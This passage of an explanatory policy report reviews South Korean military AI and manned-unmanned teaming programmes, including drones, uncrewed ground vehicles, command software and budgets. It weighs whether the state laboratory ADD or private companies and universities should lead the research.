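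The drone has a three-metre wingspan and some protection against jamming. It may be the medium strike drone that Korean Air has been developing with ADD. The company exhibited a prototype of that drone alongside LOWUS, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. The descriptions are similar but do not establish that the two are the same aircraft.

The medium-altitude reconnaissance drone, or MUAV, is much further along. Korean Air developed it with LIG Nex1 (now LIG D&A) and Hanwha Systems, while DAPA and ADD supervised. Production began in December 2023 with an order for 12 aircraft. In late 2025 Korean Air expected the MUAV to enter service by September 2026, but according to Janes, DAPA later gave the date as 2027. DAPA said that 90% of the drone was domestically sourced and that it had overcome technical problems during development, but did not specify the problems.

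The Air Force chief of staff, Son Seok-rak, called the MUAV a significant first step towards a manned-unmanned force (Rajkumar, 2026, *Korean Air rolls out first production Medium Altitude UAV*). "First step" is about right, because 나 and 김 do not count a drone that operates independently as teaming. Buying the MUAV does not by itself create a teamed force, but the drone could become part of one if it passed its images directly to crewed aircraft.

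### Command software and the next tank

The battlefield-recognition project predates Defense Innovation 4.0. In 2020 a defence technology centre affiliated with ADD chose Hanwha Systems as preferred bidder, the step before a contract. The budget was 15 billion won over four years. That is more than the average of about 9.5 billion won for the 17 command-decision projects that KRIT's Kim counted in 2023, but still modest for software intended to change how commanders work.

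Hanwha Systems was to build software that collects battlefield and tactical data in real time and gives a commander several analyses of the situation. It would also develop the underlying data platform and connect it to battle simulations. According to Yang, in *Hanwha Systems Develops Korea's First Defense AI Advisor*, a later system would use this work to recommend operations suited to the unit's size and the commander's rank.

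ADD's known role was using its affiliated centre to choose Hanwha Systems as the developer. Yang's description comes from the company at the start of the project, so it covers what Hanwha Systems hoped to build and includes no test results. Four years of work from 2020 would have ended in about 2024, but it is unclear whether the software met its goals or reached any unit.

Bahk does not say who made the Army software that recommended weapons at Yangpyeong in October 2026. It may have come from this project, which has a similar purpose, but several companies are working on tools of this kind.

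ADD's role in the successor to the K2 tank is also unclear. In *땅·하늘·바다에도…사람 대신 무인체계가 등장하는 시대*, 최 (2026) reports that Hyundai Rotem is developing the tank with ADD and KRIT, but does not explain which parts ADD is responsible for. The company envisions two forms of teaming, one in which the crew uses a drone carried on the tank and another in which the crew controls uncrewed ground vehicles, legged robots and uncrewed tanks at the same time.

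In October 2026, Hyundai Rotem vice president Kim Myeong-geun said the tank would have more sensors and use AI for command and for aiming its weapons. *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons* (Kim, 2026) reports that he expected "system development" in the early to mid-2030s. That phase covers the complete weapon and comes before production, so crews are unlikely to receive the tank before the second half of the 2030s. The tank is still a research project with ambitious goals, and no tests of it have been published.

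### What belongs to companies and the Army

The Arion-SMET is South Korea's first multipurpose uncrewed ground vehicle selected for military use. It can follow a soldier, carry about 450 kilograms of supplies to a set destination and aim a remotely controlled machine gun while moving. Hanwha Aerospace signed a mass-production contract with DAPA on 4 September 2026. *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield* (Bahk, 2026) reports that deliveries to Army and Marine Corps infantry will begin in 2027. 최 says the vehicle will enter service in 2028, which could refer to a later stage of the same process.

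On this evidence, ADD should not get credit for the Arion-SMET. Development began in 2016 as a civil-military cooperation project, so a public laboratory may have helped early on, but Bahk does not mention one. Hanwha Aerospace developed the vehicle through three generations and revised it after earlier trials, which included testing by the US Department of Defense. The company said the vehicle completed the South Korean military's selection tests without a mechanical failure. That is an encouraging sign of reliability, but it does not show how well the software recognises targets.

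Park Mae-hun, who heads Hanwha Aerospace's teaming research centre, said that when the system identifies something from video, a person must check it and decide whether to treat it as hostile and open fire, because an AI recommendation alone is not enough. This is how the company intends the weapon to work. It would be more reassuring to know how much time the operator has and how often operators catch the software's mistakes.

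In the Army's TIGER+ exercise, troops operated 19 reconnaissance drones of nine types, sent machines into a minefield ahead of soldiers, and used drones and uncrewed vehicles for resupply. Bahk does not credit ADD with any of the AI or uncrewed equipment. ADD had worked on some of the other hardware, such as the K2 tanks designed decades ago, but that work is not an achievement in manned-unmanned teaming.

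The exercise was also a press demonstration with simulated enemies. It shows that the Army can connect these systems in a prepared setting. In July 2026, the Army began separate trials of a harder task, combining soldiers and machines in one squad. It plans to extend the trials to a company in 2027 and a battalion in 2028.

Companies have demonstrated their own AI. On 16 September 2026, Korean Air flew a swarm of 22 drones at a defence ministry event, using its own battlefield management system. Two scout drones used AI to identify targets automatically, and the demonstration included a simultaneous strike. *대한항공, 독자 개발 'AI 군집 드론' 비행·동시타격 시연 성공* (함, 2026) reports that the company describes the technology as its own. Korean Air is ADD's partner on LOWUS, but that is not a reason to credit ADD with the swarm.

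In May 2026, LIG D&A connected four real uncrewed boats to a simulator by satellite. The boats practised hunting a submarine and responding to a ship crossing the disputed maritime boundary with North Korea. LIG D&A said its software cut the time from detection to engagement to a tenth of what it had been. 최, who describes the demonstration, gives neither time, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

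Hanwha Systems demonstrated mine clearance at a naval base in Busan in August. A large language model planned the search, an uncrewed boat and an underwater vehicle looked for mines, and other software analysed the results to choose where to clear. An uncrewed boat and a crewed minesweeper then carried out the clearance. This was closer to teaming than a display of drones alone, because crewed and uncrewed vessels worked on the same task.

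Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), which makes the KF-21, may get ahead of ADD in teaming crewed aircraft with drones. It recently flew an FA-50 in formation with a small jet drone that it developed with its own money. The flight lasted about 20 minutes at roughly 360 kilometres per hour, with the aircraft 9 to 30 metres apart. Liu reports that KAI plans another formation flight in December 2026, as part of a stage in which the FA-50 pilot directs the drone from the air. If that works, KAI will have done on a small scale what ADD plans to do with LOWUS in 2027.

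LOWUS is the harder project because it can weigh 38 times as much at take-off as KAI's 150-kilogram drone and has to be stealthy. So far, KAI has shown that the two aircraft can fly close together safely, which is necessary for teaming but falls well short of fighting together. The drone carries KAI's AI pilot, KAILOT, but Liu does not say how much of the flying it did. According to Liu, the technology from these tests is supposed to go into the two-seat KF-21, with LOWUS as its wingman. KAI's work and ADD's could therefore end up in the same system.

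Liu puts the 2027 public budget for AI and manned-unmanned teaming at 772.7 billion won, up 56% from 496.8 billion, but does not say how much would go to ADD. Liu's figure for the whole defence budget is higher than the one the National Assembly approved, so the final amount for AI may be lower too.

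## Should ADD lead military AI research, or should companies and universities?

There is a stronger case for companies to build the general-purpose AI that the military will use, and for ADD to do the work that needs weapons expertise and has no civilian customer. Most complaints about South Korean military AI concern procurement rules and access to data, which ADD does not control. Since late 2025 the government has placed most of its new AI programmes outside ADD, but there is no clear sign that it has taken existing work away from the agency.

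### The case against relying on a state laboratory

Military research used to be ahead of civilian research. The internet, an example the lawyer Lee Sang-jik gives in *국방AI 활성화는 어디서 시작해야 할까* (2026), grew out of a network that the American defence department built in 1969, and businesses could use it from 1991. In AI, technology now mostly moves from civilians to the military. The defence ministry acknowledged in 2022 that civilian AI was ahead, and according to the survey cited by KRIT's Kim, South Korea is further behind the world leader in defence AI than in civilian AI.

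That survey is limited evidence because it compares each sector with the leading country and does not measure the gap between a Korean company's software and ADD's.

ADD already contracts some of its AI research to companies. Lee (2026) reports in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* that Hyundai Rotem and the AI developer NC AI won an ADD project to build modular robots and a simulator for training them. NC AI will lead work on the "world model", software that predicts how physical surroundings will change. In March, NC AI unveiled a small world model that came close to Nvidia's Cosmos on 18 tasks, using about a quarter of the processors that the best models need. ADD presumably preferred to build on existing work rather than start from nothing.

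Outsiders have also found defence research hard to enter. AI firms mostly worked as subcontractors to ADD or the large arms makers. Leading universities had little reason to take part because the market was small and they could not freely use the intellectual property. As late as 2023, Naver, Samsung and SK showed little interest.

Yu Kyung-bum, who runs the defence business of Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, said in a talk that only certain companies used to get ministry contracts but that technology firms now can too (정, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 전장⋯민군 융합으로 함께 진화*). Organisations outside ADD already led more than half of defence research projects in 2022.

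Connections still seem to matter, though. Samsung SDS is recruiting a former Navy captain as an adviser and ITCEN Group a former Army brigadier general, according to 강 (2026) in *★ 품는 IT기업, 국방 AX 앞두고 軍 네트워크 확보 경쟁*. Both companies want to be ready for a new military command system, whose first phase starts in 2027, and a planned defence AI data centre. Former officers' knowledge of how the military works helps in designing software, but companies also want their contacts. Small firms and university laboratories will find it harder to compete through contacts.

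Slow procurement is a more serious problem for AI than for most weapons. Yu estimates that the military takes about ten years to adopt a weapon. An AI model would be badly out of date by then, so Yu wants a system that pays for continual improvement instead of a single delivery. South Korea makes this harder by splitting procurement between DAPA, which buys weapons, and the ministry, which handles much of the ordinary computing. A software upgrade that changes what a weapon can do fits neither arrangement well.

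Choi Byung-wook, a specialist at SK Telecom, gave a more specific example at a seminar in Seoul on 12 August 2026. He described a project that needed at least 3 billion won for infrastructure alone, but the form for requesting it capped the total budget at 1 billion won. *국방 AI도 '풀스택'* (이, 2026) also reports that Son Dae-kwon, a former head of the Army's logistics command, told the seminar that officials were considering more flexible budget limits for AI. Yu and Choi both work for companies that would gain from looser rules, but a limit below the cost of the necessary equipment is still a bad rule.

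*국방 AI 최대 숙제는 데이터* (김, 2026) reports that Kim Young-sum, head of the software company Konan Technology, called obtaining military data the biggest task facing defence AI firms. But access alone would not be enough. Choi said that the military organises data around separate systems, which often do not connect and sometimes do not match. Kang Min-jun, also of SK Telecom, added that most battlefield data is material such as satellite images and communications. A language model cannot use this material until someone has organised it under common definitions.

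### The case for ADD

Replacing ADD with a company would solve few of these problems, because the new developer would face the same request form and disconnected data. Better arguments against ADD leading are that civilian researchers are ahead in AI and that the research system is closed. Both are reasons to hire more outsiders, though not necessarily to put them in charge.

유 (2026) explains in *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM···IT 기업의 '국방 AI' 출사표* that security and control over data make it hard for the South Korean military to use foreign AI. This is a reason to prefer South Korean developers, and domestic IT companies see it as a business opportunity. The need for secrecy is a weaker argument for a state laboratory, because arms makers such as Hanwha Systems already handle sensitive military work. ADD's more distinctive advantage is that it does not need to sell the result to anyone else, so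 it has less reason to reuse what it learns from secret data in a commercial product.

A better argument for ADD leading is that some projects take a long time and have no commercial market. Yu admits that defence work is difficult and slow to produce results, and attributes Naver Cloud's interest to a sense of mission. That may be sincere, but a company can still stop the work when profits fall. The domestic engine for ADD's wingman aircraft and software for fighting under heavy jamming both need a funder willing to wait for results.

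Yu's argument for concentrating AI development could also help ADD. Yu estimates that the US defence budget is about 20 times South Korea's, yet the United States concentrates AI development in a few organisations because the work needs so much capital. Yu wants South Korea to pool its computing power and expertise too. Naver Cloud would hope to be one of the organisations chosen, but the same reasoning supports a strong national laboratory over many small projects.

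ADD also has a limited advantage in testing. Few software companies can fire live weapons or jam radios on their own land, while ADD has an institute for testing advanced weapons. However, access to a range does not guarantee a realistic trial. ADD says its attack drone flew steadily on land but crashed twice at sea. The government could also let companies use the ranges without asking ADD to design the software.

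ADD's most visible advantage is its record in weapons development. Then defence minister Ahn Gyu-back visited the agency on 10 April 2026 and credited its researchers with the international success of Korean weapons, naming the K9 howitzer, the KF-21 fighter, frigates and submarines. Ahn also gave an award to Kang Gyeong-tae, a researcher on the Cheongung-II air defence missile, according to 국방부's *Lower Barriers and Ensure Conditions for Unhindered Research* (2026).

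These are real achievements, although companies built the weapons and did much of the development. They are also mostly in hardware. Developing a missile over ten years takes patience and engineering skill, but it doesn't show that a laboratory can update an AI model every few months.

Ahn promised to remove unnecessary institutional barriers and let researchers pursue the work they wanted. One researcher, Kim Hyo-chang, asked for more varied research and more active government support. Ahn answered that direction mattered more than speed, and offered to improve conditions for talented people and look into weaknesses in recruitment. The ministry's account does not specify those weaknesses or which rules would change. Recruitment is a concern for AI because ADD competes with Naver, Samsung and SK for the same people.

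Kwak Ki-ho, the head of ADD's AI institute, sounded more urgent in a talk to IT executives on 21 July 2026. According to 정, Kwak said that using connected data quickly matters more than having better weapons, referred to the wars in Iran and Ukraine, and called defence AX a matter of survival.

This is a good argument for adopting AI quickly, but it could support either side on who should develop it. ADD knows many of the weapons that would have to work together, while companies like Naver have more experience running large data systems. The argument is also striking coming from an ADD official, since the agency is best known for better weapons.

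The best reason to keep a capable ADD may be that the government needs someone to check what companies sell it. At the August seminar, Lieutenant Colonel Shin Sang-woo of the national AI strategy committee's support team said that the military needs enough expertise to lead AI projects from start to finish, even with civilian help. Shin was talking about the military in general, but ADD is one of the few places that could supply such expertise, if it can recruit the people.

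### What the government has done

Government decisions since November 2025 mostly favour the critics. The table lists only published roles, so ADD may have unpublished roles in some of these measures.

| Date | Measure | Who runs it | ADD's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Review of defence AI policy | Defence minister | None reported |
| December 2025 | Agreement on AI in defence and industry | Four ministries | Not a party; may have to share facilities |
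| June 2026 | Robot and simulator project | ADD, with Hyundai Rotem and NC AI | Leads |
| August 2026 | AI platform for military command | Defence ministry; Hanwha Systems and Naver Cloud are preferred bidders | None reported |
| August 2026 | AX Sprint, 20 projects | Defence ministry; Samsung SDS leads one project team | None reported |
| August 2026 | Rapid-acquisition plans | DAPA | None reported |
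| October 2026 | First of five AX hubs | Defence ministry and Ajou University | None reported |

About 30 officials attended the review on 18 November 2025, including the vice chiefs of staff of the armed services. The Ministry of National Defense planned to start with better administration, training, regional hubs and the AX Sprint programme, and to introduce "AI combat staff" to assist commanders later. The published account doesn't mention ADD, but this means little because a policy meeting could easily be held without it.

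The agreement of 3 December 2025 could affect ADD more. The ministries responsible for science, defence, industry and small businesses agreed to base AI in defence and industry on a home-grown foundation model, a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. They also promised to give companies opportunities to demonstrate their products and to help them use defence research facilities. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Ministries Join Forces to Accelerate AI Transformation* does not name ADD, but the promise would be of little use to companies if it excluded the country's main weapons laboratory.

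At the same event, Im Moon-young, a senior government adviser and vice chair of the national AI strategy committee, called for procurement suited to AI and for security and data rules that allow more work with companies. Both are among the critics' main demands.

AX Sprint takes AI that already works in civilian life and tries it in military units. The government will spend 40 billion won (roughly 30 million US dollars) on 20 projects by 2027, according to *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation* (Kim, 2026).

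The team led by Samsung SDS will develop a secure phone that can control drones from different manufacturers and translate during operations with American troops. Samsung already has relevant experience, having supplied tactical phones to the US Army since 2018. Other projects cover weather forecasting, military medicine, maintenance and the security of AI-written code. Civilian firms are a sensible choice for most of this work, and ADD loses little by leaving it to them.

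DAPA wants to apply the same urgency to weapons. In August 2026 it proposed an Act on Defense Advanced Capabilities Projects and faster pilot projects for AI and unmanned systems. Its commissioner, Lee Yong-chul, promised to change how the military acquires advanced weapons. Faster buying should help companies with finished products more than laboratories doing early research. But Kim reports that DAPA also wants to develop AI chips, robots and engines for future fighters, and ADD already works on aircraft engines. The defence and trade ministries had agreed in June to cooperate more on AI, drones and aircraft engines (Bae, 2026, *Defense, trade ministries join forces to accelerate AI transformation, boost defense exports*).

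The five AX hubs could bypass ADD more directly, because they connect universities and companies with the armed forces. The Yongsan hub will serve the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Pangyo and Daejeon the Army, Yangjae the Air Force, and Busan the Navy and Marine Corps. Jhoo reports that about 150 people from government, universities and defence companies attended the opening at Pangyo.

Hannam University in Daejeon will run the shared computing equipment for all five hubs. Its partners include the telecoms company KT and a state institute for scientific information. They will install servers with Nvidia's B300 processors, help prepare data and advise on AI projects. 양 (2026), in *한남대, 268억 규모 '국방 AI 인재양성사업' 주관기관 선정*, puts the funding at 26.8 billion won up to 2030, including 10 billion in the first year. The programme's official purpose is to train AI specialists. The hubs may eventually compete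 with ADD for research, but at this size they are more likely to train some of the people ADD needs.

Other state bodies are also joining military AI research. In September 2026, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute agreed to work with the Korea Military Academy on AI that helps soldiers understand their surroundings, according to Financial News' *ETRI-Korea Military Academy to Develop AI-Based Future Defense Technologies* (2026). The military could therefore rely less on ADD without handing the work to private companies.

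### Is ADD's share shrinking?

ADD's role in command software is probably shrinking. In 2020 a centre affiliated with ADD chose Hanwha Systems to build battlefield-recognition software, with a budget of 15 billion won. In 2026 the defence ministry itself commissioned a large AI platform for command and control, and a team of Hanwha Systems and Naver Cloud became the preferred bidder. The work is due to run for 42 months from September 2026 and cost 24.2 billion won, according to 강 (2026), in *242억원 '국방 특화 LLM' 사업 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소시엄 우협 선정*. The two projects have similar aims and both involve Hanwha Systems, but ADD has no reported role in choosing the developer of the second.

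Two contracts are too few to show a trend, and the sums are small. The command platform, AX Sprint and the hubs' shared equipment will cost 91 billion won in total over several years. That is about 6% of ADD's 2022 budget, and less than an eighth of the 772.7 billion won Liu gives for public spending on AI and manned-unmanned teaming in 2027. Most of the money goes elsewhere, and nobody outside the government can calculate ADD's share because there is no public breakdown.

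The government seems to be bringing in other developers faster than it is cutting back ADD. The agency still leads the robot project and is still developing its wingman aircraft with Korean Air. It could keep all of that work and still have a smaller share, because the total is growing. The new command system and the AI data centre will be a better test, since both are large projects and IT companies are already preparing to bid.
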